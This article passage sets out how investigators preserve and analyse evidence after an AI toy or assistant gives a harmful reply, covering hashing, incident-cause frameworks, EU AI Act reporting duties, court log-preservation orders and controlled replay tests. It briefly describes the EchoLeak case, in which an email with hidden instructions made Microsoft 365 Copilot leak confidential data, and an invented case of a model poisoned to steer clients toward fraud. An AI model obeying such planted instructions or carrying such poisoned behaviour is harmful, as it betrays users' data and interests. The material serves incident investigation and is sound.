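1. Suspend automatic deletion for the affected device and conversation, and ask every supplier to do the same. A supplier that deletes prompts after 30 days will not wait for the toymaker's investigation.
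2. Export the trace and the audio in their original formats.
3. Calculate a cryptographic hash of each exported file and send the list of hashes to somebody outside the company.
4. Save the model version, the instructions, the routing rules and all their settings. A toymaker that rents its model cannot copy it, so it has to ask the supplier to keep that version available.
5. Save the retrieved text exactly as the model received it, along with the web pages it came from.
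6. Record everyone who opens, copies or moves the evidence, with the time and the reason. This record is the chain of custody.
7. Fix the fault.

If the toy might harm another child in the meantime, the company should switch off its conversations immediately, without altering the logs or settings. It should not keep the toy running to preserve evidence.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, always produces a 256-bit code, whether the file is one word or ten hours of audio. The same file always gives the same code, but changing "berry" to "battery" in a transcript would change about half of the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 code. If an investigator recalculates the hash a year later and gets the same result, they can be confident that the file is unchanged.

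A hash cannot establish that a file was genuine when it was hashed. An engineer who edits a log on Monday and hashes it on Tuesday gets a valid hash of a false log, so the company should hash the files early and give the hashes to an outsider. Converting a recording to another format changes its hash even if it sounds identical, so investigators should keep the original and work on copies.

### What ordinary forensics leaves out

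AI systems are harder to preserve than a seized computer disk, which an investigator can examine again a year later. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) says that the established guidance needs additions for prompts, retrieved text, tool-call records and the models themselves.

A supplier may update the model before anyone investigates, so one proposal is "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a reply and the exact model, settings and retrieved text that produced it. There is no standard way to do this yet. Without one, someone who tests a toy in December after an incident in November has to assume that the model hasn't changed.

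Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears, so that investigators know what to collect first. The model's working memory disappears first, then the assembled prompt, which is usually lost with the request unless somebody logged it. Stored logs last longer, and the model's weights and training data last longest. The people who first notice the harm usually have the least access to this longer-lasting evidence, because the supplier holds it.

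The ranking does not include audio, but for a voice assistant the user's audio belongs near the top, since many products delete it as soon as they answer.

*Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) proposed AI forensics as a discipline. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) set out two basic questions: did the AI system cause the incident, and why? The second paper mainly concerns deliberate sabotage. In its example, an attacker buys a delivery drone, alters it to drop a parcel on a person, and then restores the original settings to hide the change. A toymaker that overwrites its instructions after a complaint could destroy the same kind of evidence without meaning to.

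Schneider and Breitinger also warn that even investigators who know the type of system involved may struggle to get an identical copy. Two models trained in the same way can differ because of random starting values, the order of the training data and small hardware variations. Buying another of the same toy is therefore useful, but it may not behave exactly like the first.

How much an investigator can conclude depends largely on what they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's supplier can inspect the training data and trace the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned examples. The firm has logs and prompts but not the model, and reaches its conclusion with medium confidence. An outside regulator can demonstrate the harmful behaviour but cannot tell whether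 it came from the model or its input, and by then the supplier has updated the model.

### Classes of cause and the records needed to test them

Investigators also need some way to decide which records to request. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes. They use three classes:

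- System factors are present whenever anyone uses the product. They include training data, training methods, the developer's instructions and the "scaffolding", the ordinary software that connects the model to everything else.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that a model thinks like a person.

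One incident can involve all three classes, so they work better as a checklist than as categories for sorting incidents. In the invented battery case, the recogniser is part of the system, but its false transcript reaches the model as bad information, which is a contextual factor. Reassuring the parent without asking which berry the boy had eaten would be a cognitive error, because the model would be drawing a conclusion from too little information.

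Ezell and colleagues then list the information that investigators need to test each possibility:

| Kind of information | Examples | Mainly useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, user prompts, outside text, written reasoning, replies, timestamps | All three classes |
| System documentation and access | Change logs, version, random seed, access to the model | System factors and replay |
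| Tool information | Version, permissions, errors, state before and after use | Contextual factors |

Their list includes the user's prompts but not the audio that a speech recogniser transcribed to produce them, so a toymaker should add the audio. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when someone needs to investigate. Sensitive uses, such as financial decisions, may justify a longer period from the start. An incident report can leave out private details, as long as investigators can request the full record.

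Investigators often can't determine the cause of an incident from public information alone. In 2025, researchers reported a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make it reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public advisories that Copilot's defences had not caught the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for a real request or had recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. These two failures need different fixes, and only the logs could show which one had occurred.

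The framework is still a proposal and is largely untested as a way to find causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" and points out that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk.

### When the law requires a report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement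 or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without it. This resembles the test used in replay but applies to the whole assistant, so a company would have to report a child's injury whether the fault lay in the recogniser or the model. The draft covers serious psychological illness that impairs important parts of a person's life, so an incident in which a toy briefly frightened a child would probably fall below the threshold.

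The provider must also investigate without delay. Before it has informed the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, alterations can include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, disabling monitoring tools, and modifying log files. A toymaker that replaced the recogniser on the evening of an incident and informed the authorities a week later would probably break the rule. The company must inform the authorities first, but the article does not require it to wait for permission, so the rule should not prevent an urgent repair.

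For now, these duties have almost no practical effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended timetable, under which most of the Act, including Article 73, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the definition of a high-risk system is among the rules postponed to December 2027 or later, so until then no provider counts as high-risk and has to report.

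Other duties already apply, though each covers only part of the problem:

- Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This could reach the models behind the largest chatbots, but its scope is disputed. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.
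- Since 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. If a hacker made an internet-connected toy threaten a child, this law could apply. It would not cover a toy that composed the threat by itself.
- In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act requires makers, importers and sellers to report products that create an unreasonable risk of serious injury. A toy that told children to swallow pills might well qualify.

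Regulators can also ask questions without waiting for a report. In November, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Assistant logs in court

A court can order a company to keep logs that it would otherwise delete. In the best-known example, news organisations led by The New York Times were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's outputs preserved as possible evidence that it reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Willison points out that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying developers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

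OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and broke its promises to users. Its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes the request as based on speculation that the newspapers might find something useful. On 27 May the court clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. But district judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's wider objections. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, he suggested that the company's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

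The two sides later agreed to end the general duty. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts associated with websites the newspapers had named.

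The order applied only to future deletions, so it could not recover anything OpenAI had already erased. It also had no effect on developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or replies. If a toymaker has such an agreement and keeps no logs of its own, neither company has a record of the conversation that a court could order it to keep.

In an earlier dispute, police wanted any recordings from an Amazon Echo after a man died in a hot tub at its owner's house in Bentonville, Arkansas, in November 2015. Amazon resisted, arguing that the US Constitution's free speech protections covered both users' requests and Alexa's replies, and that the state had to show a compelling need. The owner, who was charged with murder, agreed to release the recordings in March 2017, so the court never ruled on Amazon's argument. Prosecutors dropped the charge that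 November.

One reason to preserve logs is that companies otherwise delete them on a schedule, often before an injured person has found a lawyer. Another is that the company holding the logs may have the most to lose from what they show. However, almost all the conversations covered by a general preservation order come from people with no connection to the dispute. Someone who deleted a chat about an illness or a marriage had good reason to think it was gone, and a large store of such chats is an attractive target for thieves.

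For a harmful reply, a narrow order can avoid most of this conflict. The investigator needs the conversation in question, others with similar transcripts or replies, and perhaps a small random sample for comparison. The list of accounts in the OpenAI agreement is closer to this approach than the original order was. A narrow order works only if someone acts quickly, because nobody can search for similar conversations after the company deletes them.

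### What an outsider can collect

Parents and journalists usually start without these records. They should first get a continuous video that includes both the user's words and the reply, and keep the original file. If nobody was filming, everyone present should write down the exact words before discussing them.

The table ranks the other evidence roughly by how much it can establish about the cause:

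| Evidence | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and transcript from a data-access request | A mishearing, if the assistant used that transcript | The company may have deleted one or both |
| Conversation history in an app | What the recogniser wrote, if the app displays its transcript | The transcript may come from a separate recogniser |
| Repeated, controlled tests | Whether the voice, the words or the earlier conversation affects the reply | The product may have changed since the incident |
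| The device's memory | That a fixed phrase or a saved recording is stored in the toy | Most of the system may be on a server |
| Network records | When the toy contacted the internet, and which servers | Encryption hides the content |
| The video alone | What each side said | It contains no direct evidence of what happened inside |

Public records can occasionally do better than any of these, as Wikipedia's edit history did for Alexa's answer about heartbeats.

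Under European data protection law, people can request a copy of their personal data, and a parent can usually do this for a small child. The request should ask for the audio, the transcript, the reply and the times. A company normally has a month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex. A supplier with a 30-day deletion period could therefore erase the evidence before the answer is due, so the parent should also ask the company in writing to preserve it immediately. The parent should keep the account too, since deleting it could erase evidence. If nobody can identify the maker, as with My Baby Bunny, the seller or the operator of an app may still hold some data.

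Investigators should screenshot the app history immediately, with the date and the app's version visible. They should keep the device switched off until they are ready to test it, because an update could replace its software. Opening the device to copy the memory chip may damage it, so this should come after the tests. A recording of "I can't help with killing you" stored on the device would be nearly conclusive evidence of a script, but its absence would mean little, because the script could be on a server.

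A technician can record a toy's internet traffic by routing it through a computer. Even if the traffic is encrypted, the addresses may reveal which companies are involved, unless it passes through the toymaker's own server first. If the toy gives the same reply with the internet disconnected, it must contain everything needed to produce that reply. A home router may still have a list of connections from the day of the incident, but it rarely keeps anything more.

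### Repeating the exchange

Testing is the outsider's best substitute for logs. The tester should play recorded questions through the same loudspeaker, at the same volume and distance, so that the toy receives nearly the same sound each time. The tester should start a new conversation for each trial, repeat the same lead-up, and run the trials in random order in case the toy changes during the day. No child should be in the room during testing.

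Changing one thing at a time separates the explanations:

| Change | If the toy misheard | If a routing rule misfired | If the model composed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in a clear, different voice | Harm should fade | Harm should remain | Harm should remain |
| Same meaning in words that sound different | Harm should fade | Harm should fade if the rule depends on one word | Harm should often remain |
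| Same question without the earlier conversation | Harm should often remain | Harm should often remain | Harm may fade |

A tester who suspects a mishearing can also say the words the assistant may have heard. If "What does suicidal mean?" repeatedly produced the bunny's strange reply, mishearing would become much more plausible.

Suppose, in an invented test, the original speaker's recording produces a harmful reply in 12 of 40 trials and a clear recording of another voice produces none in 40. If the voice made no difference, the chance that all 12 harmful replies would fall in the first group is

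(40/80) × (39/79) × ... × (29/69) ≈ 0.00009

or about 1 in 11,000. Something about the first recording clearly matters. A mishearing is the obvious explanation, though a direct-audio model might be reacting to the speaker's tone.

How far this should change an investigator's mind depends on how well each explanation predicts the result. Schneider and Breitinger pose a similar question when they ask how likely a suspect AI was to behave as observed, compared with other models. In Bayes' rule,

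odds after the test = odds before × P(result | misheard) / P(result | not misheard)

If the investigator thinks such a result has a 60% chance after a mishearing and a 5% chance otherwise, the ratio is 12, and even odds become 12 to 1 in favour of a mishearing. A toy's apology has a ratio close to 1, because the toy would probably apologise either way. The percentages are judgements, so the resulting odds are only as reliable as they are, but writing them down lets other people challenge them.

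### The verdict without internal records

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend grading each claim separately, and treating findings made from outside the system as findings about its behaviour. An investigator with a good video can firmly conclude that the toy gave a particular reply to a particular question. The investigator should normally record the cause as "undetermined", followed by the most likely explanation and the reasons for it. For My Baby Bunny, that means "undetermined, probably a mishearing". Successful controlled tests could justify "very probably", but only the transcript or an equivalent record could establish the cause.

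A finding of "model misbehaviour" needs particularly strong outside evidence, because even conversations as long and coherent as those with the teddy bear Kumma cannot rule out the toymaker's instructions as the cause.

A regulator can act on the assistant's behaviour alone, and may be able to get the missing records. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The amended Act also lets the AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to explain their systems and retain relevant data. A parent who sends a continuous video and a table of test results gives officials a specific conversation to ask about, but the officials still need to find a company that has logs of that conversation.
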